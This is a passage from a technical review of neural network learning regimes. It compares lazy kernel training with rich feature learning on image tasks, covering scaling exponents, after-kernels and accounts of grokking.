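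The kernels depended heavily on whitening the images. Whitening raised a five-layer kernel's accuracy from 77.7% to 85.8%, but raised the matching network's only from 87.8% to 89.8%. The network can presumably learn to reweight its inputs, whereas someone has to do this for a fixed kernel in advance. The kernel's gain is a little unexpected, because whitening stops broad patches of light and dark from dominating an image, and this should hurt a kernel if the label depends mostly on those patches. These convolutional kernels apparently needed the finer detail as well.

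### Kernels trained on millions of images

Augmentation gives networks another advantage, since they can train on a freshly altered copy of an image with almost no extra computation, while a kernel method has to compare every copy with every other. *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* estimated that 100 copies of each image would make the kernel matrix 10,000 times as large and could make solving the regression a million times slower. In the same paper, random crops and masked patches raised the network's accuracy from 93.4% to 96.0%, but the kernel could not use them to the same extent.

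Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, avoided part of this problem by spreading the calculation over many machines. They used an iterative solver, with a correction for poor conditioning, instead of inverting the kernel matrix. They expanded CIFAR-10 to 20 times its size with flips, crops and changes of colour and contrast. A ten-layer convolutional kernel then reached 91.2%, to their knowledge the highest published figure for a kernel method at the time. This was still almost five points below the 96.0% network, though that network, unlike the kernel, also used masked patches.

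They also trained kernels on CIFAR-5m, a set of several million synthetic images from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. A ten-layer kernel trained on 1.6 million of these images scored 89.5% on held-out synthetic images, about the same as a ResNet-18 at 89.4%. The kernel was not derived from a ResNet-18, so although this comparison shows that a good kernel can match a particular network's accuracy, it doesn't show that the network behaves like its own kernel.

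Reaching this accuracy required a lot of computation, and the largest kernel, for five million images, took up about 100 terabytes. Outside image classification, similar kernels beat the best reported methods on three of six versions of a protein-prediction task, so fixed kernels can be useful even where they don't describe how networks learn.

### How fast the error falls with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can mislead, because the model that is ahead with 1,000 examples may be behind with 100,000. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how quickly the test error falls as the number of training examples P grows. They fitted the curve

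error ≈ A (1/P + c)^β

where A and c are constants, and c allows for a minimum error that more data can't remove. The exponent β describes the rate of improvement. Well above the minimum, the error is proportional to P^(−β).

The experiment compared three models: a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, its empirical tangent kernel at initialisation, and the infinite kernel of the same architecture. The task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, which has enough images to measure the exponents over a wide range of P. All three models used the NTK parameterisation and the same optimiser, learning rate, momentum and batch size, and training stopped at each model's lowest test error.

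This design makes all three models converge to the same predictor as the width goes to infinity, so any difference between them must come from finite width. The comparison excludes other kernels because a better kernel could exist that has nothing to do with how this network learns.

| Model | Exponent β | Fall in error with 10 times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 51% | 10 times as much |
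| Infinite kernel | 0.213 | 39% | 26 times as much |
| Empirical kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | 35% | 42 times as much |

The last two columns follow from the exponents and do not account for the minimum error. Cutting the error to a quarter takes about 90 times as much data for the network and almost 700 times as much for the infinite kernel, a large gap from a modest difference in β.

On a second task, classifying photographed house-number digits as odd or even, the exponents were similar: 0.28 for the network, 0.22 for the infinite kernel and 0.19 for the empirical one. Here the network outperformed the infinite kernel even on small training sets, which it did not do on dogs and horses.

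Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the same differences appear for every dataset and architecture. They chose two classes and small images for both main tasks, partly to limit the computation the kernels required. The result shows that the kernel picture can fail on realistic data, but not how often it does.

### Width, learning rate and other checks

Changing the width within a practical range made little difference to the exponent. It was 0.276 with 16 channels in the first layer and 0.279 with 1,024, both well above the infinite kernel's 0.213.

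Widening the network while holding the number of examples fixed did bring it closer to the kernel limit, as the theory predicts, but eventually made it less accurate. With 4,000 images of dogs and horses, the empirical kernel's error fell steadily towards that of the infinite kernel, while the network's error fell at first and then rose towards the same value. The deterioration was clearer on the digit task, with 1,000 examples and up to 4,096 channels.

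This decline goes against the common finding that wider networks generalise better, but it depends on the parameterisation. Vyas and colleagues used the NTK scaling, and their result gives no reason to expect the same decline under μP, where features change during training at any width.

They also varied the training procedure. Training without momentum gave an exponent of 0.310, using the whole training set at every step gave 0.294, and training to convergence instead of stopping early gave 0.292. Each was clearly better than the infinite kernel's exponent under the same stopping rule. The learning rate mattered more:

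| Learning rate, relative to the main experiment | Network's exponent |
|---|---|
| 3 times as high | 0.333 |
| The same | 0.307 |
| 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |

At the lowest learning rate, the network's exponent was between those of its two kernels. Much of its advantage in this experiment therefore came from taking large steps, which the usual gradient flow theory leaves out. Training took too long for Vyas and colleagues to test whether the advantage disappears completely in the limit of tiny steps. On a small artificial task where they could reach that limit, the network still beat both kernels. They concluded that a high learning rate is important but may not be necessary.

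Vyas and colleagues also tested theories that let the tangent kernel change during training but hold fixed the next term of the Taylor expansion, which involves second derivatives. They trained the second-order expansion of the network around its initial weights, and it did not match the network's rate of improvement either.

### Kernels taken from trained networks

*Properties of the After Kernel* (2021) defines the "after-kernel" as the tangent kernel at the end of training. To test it, researchers discard the network's predictions, keep only its gradients as features, and fit a new linear model to the labels.

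When Vyas and colleagues trained a network on P images and then fitted its after-kernel to the same images, the test error was very close to the network's at every size they tried. Fitting the after-kernel to P new images worked about as well. This success wasn't guaranteed, because the new model starts with an output of zero and has to learn the task again. A kernel taken partway through training can even do better than the network it comes from. *Properties of the After Kernel* used such kernels in a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin, and for quite a while its test error was much lower than the network's.

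The lazy theory is useful because its kernel is known before training. An after-kernel exists only once the network has trained, and its quality depends on what the network learned from the data. Explaining the network's accuracy with this better kernel therefore doesn't vindicate the kernel picture, because it leaves open the main question of how training produced such a good kernel.

Vyas and colleagues also showed that no single after-kernel is enough. They trained networks on increasing numbers of images, then fitted each network's after-kernel to only 500 examples. Test error kept falling as the network's training set grew from 500 images to about a million, so the features were still improving.

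Next, they fixed the after-kernels of networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images and measured how quickly each one's error fell with more examples. The exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, lower than the initial kernel's 0.185, though the kernel from 64,000 images had lower error than the one from 16,000. The low exponents are understandable because these kernels already contain much of what could be learned from a few examples and can't change as more are added. A network that trains on all the data has an exponent of 0.307, which reflects improvements in both its fit and its features.

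### How early the kernel settles

According to *Properties of the After Kernel*, Fort and colleagues found that a kernel taken after a few epochs was already better than the initial one, and that further training improved it more gradually. This is evidence for something close to a kernel that changes only in the first few epochs and then settles. If the kernel did behave that way, theorists could treat most of training as lazy and would need a separate theory only for the beginning.

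Vyas and colleagues disputed the idea of a distinct early phase. They trained a network on 64,000 images, extracted its kernel at many points in training, and fitted each kernel to the whole training set. For roughly the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved and the network behaved like its linearised model. After that, the kernel's test error fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes until their measurements ended at 32 epochs, when the training error dropped below 5%.

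They consider the two sets of measurements compatible and attribute the disagreement to the choice of axes. Suppose a kernel's test error falls by 20% each time the training time doubles, starting from 10% after one epoch. The error is then 8% after two epochs, 4.1% after 16 and 3.3% after 32. On ordinary axes, the curve drops two points in the second epoch and less than one in the last 16, which looks like a rapid phase followed by a slow one, but the same numbers lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

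Both descriptions are accurate, but the later changes matter when deciding whether the kernel can be frozen early, even if they look small. Vyas and colleagues found that the kernels extracted after 10 and 32 epochs both improved more slowly with additional data than the network did.

Test error is only an indirect guide to when the kernel moves, though, because a kernel could slow down while its remaining changes became more useful. George and colleagues tracked the kernel directly in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by measuring its alignment with the initial kernel. At α = 1, the alignment declined steadily during training, and many ReLU neurons changed which images activated them. At α = 100, starting from the same weights, the kernel and the activation patterns barely changed. The steady decline at α = 1 supports the view that the kernel continues to change well beyond the start of training.

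### Easy images first

George and colleagues used these two training runs to study which images each regime learns first. They ranked each training image by how often networks that had not trained on it classify it correctly. This rate is high for typical examples of a class and low for unusual ones. Because the rich network learned faster overall, they compared the two networks at equal average training loss.

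Both networks learned the typical images first, but this tendency was stronger in the rich network. This resembles how balanced linear networks learn strong patterns well before weak ones.

Favouring easy images also helped against wrong labels. In a second experiment, George and colleagues gave 15% of the training images random wrong labels. At first, both networks learned only the correctly labelled images, and their loss on the mislabelled ones rose. The lazy network began to memorise the wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images was about 1.5, and the rich network began when that loss had fallen to about 1.25. The rich network had therefore learned more from the correct labels before it began to fit the wrong ones, and it reached a lower minimum test loss.

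## Fully connected networks on images: where lazy training does better

Convolutional networks usually classify images better when they learn features. But fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, often have lower test error with lazy training. Geiger and colleagues found this while measuring where the boundary between the two regimes lies.

Their main task used Fashion-MNIST. They split its ten classes of clothing at random into two groups and trained networks with three hidden layers to tell the groups apart, with 10,000 images for training and 50,000 for testing. The network's output was

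F(x) = α (f(x; w) − f(x; w₀))

with f in the NTK parameterisation. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude, varied the width n as well, and trained 10 to 20 networks from different random weights at each setting. The neurons used softplus, a smoothed version of the ReLU, and the steps were small enough to approximate gradient flow. Training stopped once the network classified every training image correctly by a fixed margin. All the networks therefore fitted their training data, and differed only in the solution they reached.

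### One boundary for every width

The test errors of networks of different widths n changed at different values of α. When the errors were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and plotted against α√n, they fell on a single curve. The relative change in the tangent kernel also depended only on α√n, and it was of order one where the test error changed. The boundary between the regimes therefore lies at α of order 1/√n.

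The NTK scaling amounts to the mean-field scaling with the output multiplied by √n, so α√n is the total multiplier relative to the mean-field scaling. A network with n = 100 and α = 1 is about as lazy as one with n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, because α√n is 10 for both. In wide networks, the test error fell as α√n rose and levelled off at about α√n = 1,000, where it matched the error of the frozen initial kernel.

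### When the kernel starts to change

Geiger and colleagues explained the boundary with a scaling argument. They divided the loss by α², so lazy training takes a time of order 1 at any α and any width. The error signal that reaches each hidden neuron is of order 1/√n, and the factors of α combine to 1/α, so the input to each neuron changes at a rate of about 1/(α√n). It changes by an order-one amount after a time

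t₁ ≈ α√n

If α√n is far above 1, training finishes long before t₁ and stays lazy. If α√n is far below 1, the neurons change before the network has fitted the data.

In the rich case, the last layer's contributions have lined up by time t₁, so f has grown from order 1 to order √n. After multiplication by α, the output is still only about α√n, which is too small to fit the labels, and the weights have to keep moving. Suppose the movement in each of the L layers of weights grows by a further factor λ. The output then grows by λ^L, so λ must be about (α√n)^(−1/L). Each gradient involves the other L − 1 layers, and the kernel multiplies two gradients, so

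growth of the kernel ≈ λ^(2(L−1)) ≈ (α√n)^(−2(L−1)/L)

With α√n = 0.001 and four layers of weights, λ is 5.6 and the kernel grows about 32,000-fold. The argument predicts the measured exponents fairly well, though it is not a proof. For three layers of weights, the predicted exponent is 1.33 and the measured one is 1.25. For six layers, they are 1.67 and 1.7. The loss curves also fit the argument. In the rich regime, the loss dropped very sharply, and the time it took to halve was proportional to α√n.

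### What width contributes

Geiger and colleagues found that the variance random initial weights cause in trained networks' outputs shrinks like 1/n in both regimes, although in lazy networks this scaling was clear only when the training set was small or the network was very wide.

They then averaged the outputs of 20 networks. At a given α√n, this ensemble had nearly the same test error at every width, and single networks approached a similar error as they widened. Greater width therefore helped mainly by reducing random variation, and an ensemble of moderately wide networks gave the same benefit. If α stays fixed while n grows, α√n also grows and training shifts from rich to lazy, so an ensemble's accuracy can peak at a finite width.

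Random variation from initialisation matters more as the training set grows. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained ReLU networks on polynomials that depend on one direction of the input. On this task, the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls as 1/P², where P is the number of training examples, while the variance of a finite network's kernel is about 1/n, where n is the width. The two are equal when P is about √n. In the experiments, the number of examples at which initialisation caused half of the test error also grew as √n. A network 100 times as wide can therefore use only about ten times as much data before random variation dominates.

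Rich networks reached that point later and had lower errors than lazy networks of the same width, as expected for a target with a single relevant direction. With enough data, even the rich networks did worse than the infinite kernel, and ensembles again removed much of the extra error.

### Which regime generalised better

Geiger and colleagues repeated the comparison on other datasets, always with two groups of classes and 10,000 training images. EMNIST contains handwritten letters.

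| Network | Data | Training method | Better regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 or 9 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | MNIST | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | EMNIST letters | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Gradient flow | Lazy |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Adam | Lazy |
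| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | MNIST, reduced to 10 numbers per image | Gradient flow | Rich, slightly |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Adam | Rich |
| Convolutional, 4 hidden layers | Fashion-MNIST | Adam | Unclear |

On Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks still did better in the lazy regime after ensemble averaging, so larger random fluctuations in the rich regime cannot fully explain the gap. The exception in the table used only the ten directions in which MNIST images vary most. The convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST did best in a narrow range of intermediate α.

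The optimiser doesn't explain the difference between architectures either. With Adam on CIFAR-10, the fully connected network did better when lazy and the convolutional one when rich. But training noise can affect how well each regime does. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (2023), lazy fully connected networks did best on MNIST at the highest noise level tested, so results from gradient flow may underestimate them.

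These comparisons use one training-set size and an arbitrary grouping of classes. Geiger and colleagues cite a follow-up experiment that varied the number of examples, P, for a convolutional network on MNIST. Rich training was better at every size. Its error fell as P^(−1/2), compared with P^(−1/3) for lazy training, so halving the error took four times as much data instead of eight.

### Finite and infinite networks on all ten classes

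*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compares the two architectures on a larger scale, training on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 neurons, and their convolutional ones had eight layers of 512 channels. The table gives test accuracies for the NTK parameterisation with a small learning rate and no weight decay.

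| Architecture | Single network | Ensemble of 64 | Infinite tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, global pooling | 80.6% | 85.2% | 77.0% |

The infinite kernel beat the single fully connected network by 12 points, but most of that gap came from random initialisation, so it does not measure the harm done by feature learning. Averaging 64 networks closed almost the whole gap, and subtracting the initial output raised a single network to 51.7%. A linearised version of the finite network, which cannot learn features, scored only 48.6% alone and 58.0% as an ensemble. Geiger and colleagues averaged over initialisations in both regimes, so their comparison is better evidence of how the regimes differ.

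The usual ways of leaving the kernel regime did not bring the fully connected network up to the kernel's accuracy either. With a large learning rate, weight decay and early stopping together, it reached 55.4%. The same changes raised the convolutional network without pooling from 60.7% to 77.5%, well above its kernel.

Data augmentation reversed the result for fully connected networks. When Lee and colleagues added random crops and mirror images to those changes, the network reached 69.4%, compared with 61.5% for the tangent kernel with augmentation. The comparison favours the network somewhat, because the kernel method only averaged predictions from 50 kernels, each fitted to a different altered copy of the training set. Still, lazy training is not always better for fully connected networks on images. The trained network also won in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiment with noisy clothing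 images.

### Sparse features and smooth targets

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, proposed that learning features can hurt because rich training concentrates the network on too few directions. This concentration is useful when the target depends on only a few directions, but it makes the network's output too uneven when the target varies smoothly in very many directions.

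The simplest example is a two-layer ReLU network without biases that has to output the same value at every point of a circle. With infinitely many neurons pointing evenly in all directions, it can do so exactly. With four evenly spaced neurons, the output at angle x is |cos x| + |sin x|, which varies between 1 and 1.41. With eight neurons the variation is 8%, and with 16 it is 2%. In higher dimensions, covering all directions this evenly takes far more neurons.

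Petrini and colleagues analysed the same problem for inputs on a sphere in d dimensions. They modelled rich training as finding the fit with the smallest sum of absolute output weights, with each neuron's incoming weight vector fixed at length 1. This minimisation resembles the sparse limit of diagonal networks, and its solution generally needs at most P distinct neurons. They modelled lazy training as regression with the infinite tangent kernel.

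In three or more dimensions, the lazy predictor is smoother than the rich one because its kinks cover less of the sphere. Each ReLU neuron in the rich predictor has a kink everywhere on the boundary between the inputs that activate it and those that don't, and this boundary cuts across the whole sphere. The lazy predictor uses the tangent kernel, which averages over neurons in all directions, so each training example produces a kink only at its own position and at the opposite point. On a circle, a boundary is also just two points, so neither predictor is smoother.

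For very smooth targets, the squared test error falls as P^(−β), with

β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for lazy training

β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) for rich training

Both exponents are 4 when d = 2. When d = 5, the exponent is 2.5 for the lazy network and 1.75 for the rich one, so ten times as much data divides their errors by about 320 and 56, respectively. If the target is rough enough, its roughness limits both methods, and their errors fall at the same rate.

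The derivation is not fully rigorous, but simulations supported the predicted rates, both for constant targets in two, three and five dimensions and for random targets of varying smoothness. Petrini and colleagues also trained networks with a very small α instead of penalising the output weights. Gradient descent then found a different solution from the one the theory assumes, but it was also sparse, and its error fell at the predicted rate.

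### Small deformations of images

For images, the relevant kind of smoothness is probably insensitivity to small deformations. If every part of a photograph of a dog moves by about a pixel, the dog is still recognisable, so a good classifier's output should hardly change. There are very many such deformations, and a fully connected network's architecture does not build in insensitivity to them.

Petrini and colleagues tested this on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by measuring

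R = average of |f(deformed x) − f(x)|² / average of |f(x + noise) − f(x)|²

The deformations moved each pixel by one position on average, and the random noise changed the images by the same overall amount. The ratio accounts for some networks being more sensitive than others to any change in the input. A value of 1 means the network is equally sensitive to deformations and noise.

R was consistently lower for the lazy networks, which also had lower test errors. In a network trained on a few CIFAR-10 images, the neurons' incoming weights clustered around a few directions in the rich regime and stayed spread out in the lazy regime, as the theory predicts.

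Rich training did help the networks ignore uninformative pixels. Petrini and colleagues added noise only to the borders of Fashion-MNIST images, where there is little information about the clothing. With more training data, the rich networks became less sensitive to this noise, while the lazy networks were as sensitive to it as to noise elsewhere in the image. The benefit was evidently too small to make up for the rich networks' greater sensitivity to deformations.

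The evidence is correlational because no experiment changed a network's smoothness while keeping everything else the same. The success of data augmentation fits the explanation, though, because with random crops the network trains on shifted copies of each image and so learns directly that small shifts do not change the class.

### Why convolutional networks benefit

Convolutional networks seem to avoid the problem by becoming smooth during training, not because their architecture makes them smooth from the start. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, Petrini (2023) found that R was close to 1 before training for a range of architectures and datasets. Training reduced it greatly in modern convolutional networks but increased it in fully connected ones. Across architectures, a lower R after training went with a lower test error.

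Both architectures learn features on the same images, but training makes one smoother along deformations and the other less smooth. A large change in the tangent kernel therefore does not guarantee better generalisation, and helps only if the features the architecture tends to learn suit the target.

Convolutional networks appear to suit images better than fully connected ones partly because they share weights, which makes a pattern learned in one place available everywhere. Lee and colleagues point out that in an infinitely wide lazy network without pooling, sharing weights has no effect on the output. They suspect that a network can exploit weight sharing only far from the kernel regime. In one test, shifting the test images hurt a wide convolutional network without pooling as much as a fully connected network, but hurt a narrower convolutional network with weight decay much less.

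*Local Kernel Renormalization as a mechanism for feature learning* (2023) describes a possible mechanism for networks with one hidden layer. In a fully connected network, feature learning multiplies the whole kernel by a single number. This number cancels out in kernel regression without a penalty, so it cannot improve the predictions. In a convolutional network, training can separately change how much each local part of the image counts, which affects the predictions. The mechanism disappears if the filters at different positions do not share weights.

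### Convolutional networks can also be too rich

Even where feature learning helps, too much of it can reduce test accuracy. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, trained VGG-19 and three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the output multiplier α and the learning rate together. They compared only settings where training accuracy exceeded 99%. Every network had its highest test accuracy at an intermediate α. In one network, lowering α from 1 to 1/16 raised test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.6% to 59.8%, but lowering it further reduced accuracy.

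They explain this with a two-layer ReLU network that separates two clouds of points. With very small initial weights, the neurons turn almost exactly towards the average of the training examples in their class. This average differs from the true centre of the cloud because the sample is finite, and the error carries over to the network. With larger initial weights, the neurons point in a wider range of directions, which can include the true one but also makes it easier to fit noise. The best initial scale balances these two errors, and approaches zero only when there is enough data for the average to be accurate.

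The theory requires training examples that are unusually easy to separate, and the experiments did not use data augmentation, so the best multiplier α may differ in ordinary practice. Yeom and colleagues also found that, in a five-layer convolutional network, the best α became smaller as either the width or the number of training images grew.

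## Leaving the lazy regime during training: grokking and large learning rates

A single training run can begin lazy and become rich. This can happen slowly, long after the network has fitted its training data, or within the first few dozen steps if the learning rate is large.

The slow change in features may explain grokking, in which a network's test error falls long after its training error. Power and colleagues discovered grokking in 2022 in networks learning modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97. Kumar, Bordelon, Gershman and Pehlevan propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that such a network first fits its training data roughly as its linearised model would, and generalises only once its features change.

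### A quadratic target and a kernel that prefers linear functions

To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues looked for the simplest network that groks. Theirs has one hidden layer, with output weights fixed at 1:

f(x) = (α/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

φ(z) = z + (ε/2) z²

The target, y(x) = ½(u · x)², depends on a single direction u. Each input has d normally distributed entries of variance 1/d, and the network trains by plain gradient descent without weight decay.

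Because φ is quadratic, the network's output depends on the weights only through the mean weight vector m = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ and the matrix M = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ.

f(x) = α m · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx

In a wide network, m starts near zero and M near the identity matrix. Up to a constant factor, the initial kernel is then

K(x, x') = x · x' + ε²(x · x')²

Linear functions of the input have eigenvalue 1/d, while nearly all of the target has eigenvalue 2ε²/d². With d = 100 and ε = 0.5, these are 0.01 and 0.00005. A lazy network therefore learns linear functions 200 times as fast as the main part of the target, even though the target has no linear part.

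The average squared test error is the sum of three terms:

- (‖u‖² − αε Tr M)² / 4d², which is large if the quadratic part of the output has the wrong overall size;
- ‖αεM − uuᵀ‖² / 2d², which is large if the neurons point in the wrong directions;
- α²‖m‖² / d, the error from the unwanted linear part.

In a run that grokked, the linear term grew first as the network fit its training examples with linear functions, which raised the test loss above its starting value. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, M began to align with uuᵀ, the linear term shrank, and the test loss fell. M also appears in the tangent kernel, so the kernel changed too.

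### When the delay appears

Kumar and colleagues found that the delay in grokking depends on how well the initial kernel suits the task, how much data there is, and how lazy the network is at the start.

Lowering ε, which makes the initial kernel less suited to the quadratic target, lengthened the delay. It also lowered the final test loss, apparently because a network with poor initial features has to learn better ones. In another test, the labels were eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix. With the top eigenvector, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised.

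Grokking requires enough data for a rich network to generalise but too little for the initial kernel to do so. With 50 examples, the linear part never went away and the network failed to generalise. With 120 examples, the network grokked, and with 500, the test loss fell along with the training loss.

Finally, the network has to start lazy. Raising the output multiplier α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. If α is extremely large, the network never leaves the lazy regime and its test loss stays high. Scaling the learning rate as 1/α² kept early training equally fast for every α, so the longer delay wasn't just slower training overall. Larger initial weights had the same effect as a larger α.

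### The same control in other networks

Changing α also controlled grokking in three settings from earlier research. On MNIST, large initial weights had caused a delay, and reducing α to 0.0001 removed it without changing those weights. In a teacher-student task with tanh networks, doubling the student's initial weights had caused grokking, and changing α could either remove the delay or lengthen it. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW (Adam with weight decay), the delay almost vanished at α = 0.15.

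The transformer is also the weakest case for the theory. Its loss diverged early from that of its linearised model, long before the transformer generalised. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard the change from lazy to rich training as sufficient but not necessary for grokking. They also leave open how much data and training time the change requires.

### How weight decay ends a lazy phase

Weight decay can force a network out of the lazy regime at a predictable time. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* for smooth q-homogeneous networks with zero initial output, large initial weights and small weight decay.

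Let s be the initialisation scale and ω the strength of weight decay. After time t, the weights are close to s·exp(−ωt) times their unscaled initial values. They shrink enormously, but their direction hardly changes. The effective output multiplier is then

(s·exp(−ωt))^q

Training stays lazy as long as this is large. The multiplier falls to 1 at about

t* = (ln s)/ω

For example, if s = 100, q = 2 and ω = 0.001, the multiplier starts at 10,000, is still 100 at t = 2,300 and reaches 1 at t = 4,600. How far the weights move would be a very misleading sign that training has left the lazy regime here, because their norm falls by 99% while training is still lazy.

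The theorem shows that, in the limit of large s, the network computes the kernel solution at time ct* for any fixed c < 1. Slightly after t*, its weights meet the first-order conditions for minimizing the norm while fitting the data (or, in classification, for maximizing the margin between the classes). The change looks sudden because the multiplier drops by a constant factor in a time of order 1/ω, while the wait before the change is longer by a factor of ln s.

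Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, using 40% of all pairs. The network fitted the training set within a million steps, but its test accuracy stayed near chance before jumping to 100% at roughly ten million steps. With a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001, a time of 1/ω corresponds to five million steps, so the delay is about the right length. Larger initial weights delayed the jump. Stronger weight decay brought it forward, although too much eventually ruined the fit to the training data. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalised, but gradually.

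In diagonal linear networks, the lazy phase finds the linear classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, while the later phase favours sparse classifiers. Lyu and colleagues trained such a network on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, only three of which affected the label, and it grokked. When they instead designed a dataset to suit the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, test accuracy reached 100% early and later dropped to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking".

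### Weight norm, circuits and fixed features

An older explanation of grokking is that networks generalise best within a narrow range of weight norms, and large initial weights take a long time to shrink into that range. Lyu and colleagues object that a homogeneous network can represent the same classifier at any norm, so the norm alone cannot explain why one solution generalises better than another.

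Varma, Shah and colleagues proposed a different role for the norm in 2023. In their account, a network contains one circuit that memorises the training examples and another that generalises but takes longer to learn. The generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it achieves the same training loss with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates this efficiency to the delay before generalisation, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two solutions' norms.

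Kumar and colleagues' strongest evidence against both explanations comes from runs without weight decay. In one, a two-layer network of width 100 learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the pairs. This network and the one with the quadratic target both grokked while their weight norms increased, so grokking requires neither weight decay nor a shrinking norm. Circuit efficiency may still describe training with weight decay, and it is compatible with a change from lazy to rich training, since the memorising circuit could be the lazy solution.

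The transformer grokked with α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1. Raising the weight decay to 5 removed the delay in generalization, and then raising α to 1.4, which makes training lazier, restored it. This fits the idea that weight decay shortens the delay by moving the network out of the lazy regime.

However, a long delay alone is not evidence of feature learning. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives the example of a linear model with three weights that learns to add three numbers from a single training example, x = (1, 1, 1) with target 3. Suppose its weights start at (2, 0, 0). Gradient descent quickly moves them to about (2.33, 0.33, 0.33), which fits the example but adds other numbers wrongly. Weight decay then slowly removes the remaining difference from the correct weights, (1, 1, 1), which comes from the initialisation. With weight decay strength ω = 0.001, the training error halves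 in 0.23 units of time and this difference halves in 693. The model therefore groks, generalising long after it fits the training example, even though its kernel never changes.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, also stress that timing can't distinguish between the two explanations. In their theory of feature learning, the delay in steps is proportional to 1/(ηω), where η is the learning rate, but linear models with weight decay follow the same rule. A better test is whether the kernel changes *after* the model has fit the training set.

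They explain such a change by the small errors that weight decay leaves behind. If the kernel stayed fixed, a q-homogeneous network trained on the squared loss would miss a fraction

qω / (λ + qω)

of the target along a pattern with eigenvalue λ. With q = 2 and ω = 0.01, that is 2% for λ = 1 but 67% for λ = 0.01. The network can still classify every training example correctly, so its training accuracy hides these errors. They continue to change the kernel, and in a simplified model they strengthen it along the patterns that the task requires.

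Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on modular addition across a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths. The time to generalise followed the predicted rule. After training accuracy levelled off, the kernel became more aligned with the periodic patterns that solve the task, which a fixed-feature model can't reproduce. The simplified model assumes that errors along a useful pattern strengthen the kernel along that pattern, so it does not fully explain why the features improve.

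Another proposal is that random noise lets the network escape a poor solution. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Noise may affect the delay in some networks, but Lyu and colleagues' networks grokked with the whole training set in every batch, so noise isn't necessary for grokking either.

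### Do the features really wait?

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden features were already improving before test accuracy started to rise, whereas a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account predicts almost no improvement until then. They trained transformers and fully connected networks on modular addition, on combining permutations and on parities. To track the features, they measured how many random projections of the last hidden layer were needed to keep the classes linearly separable, a number that falls as the features improve.

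In every combination of task and architecture, a substantial part of the fall came before test accuracy began to rise, about 20% to 80% of the total for the training examples and 5% to 50% for the test examples. Meanwhile, the last layer learned in directions that suited the training examples much better than the test examples. Chou and colleagues conclude that the features improve throughout training, but more slowly than the last layer adapts to them.

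This is good evidence against a completely lazy first phase in those networks. It is weaker evidence against Kumar and colleagues' simplest examples, because most of these networks used AdamW with weight decay, which Kumar and colleagues already expected to break the linear approximation early. The measured improvement also includes the period before the networks fully fitted the training set. In modular addition, the runs that grokked started with larger output weights than the control runs that didn't, but they also differed in the amount of data or the learning rate.

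Chou and colleagues also question the MNIST example. That network started with weights six times the normal size and trained on only 1,000 images. Its features got worse before its test accuracy rose, and its final accuracy was only about 80%. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay disappeared. Reducing α may therefore have removed the effects of a bad training setup rather than sped up ordinary learning.

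### Sharp transitions with more data

Features can also change suddenly as the amount of data grows, even when training time has no effect. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, studied networks trained with noise until they reach equilibrium. The weights then follow a Bayesian posterior, which combines a prior favoring small weights with the evidence from the data.

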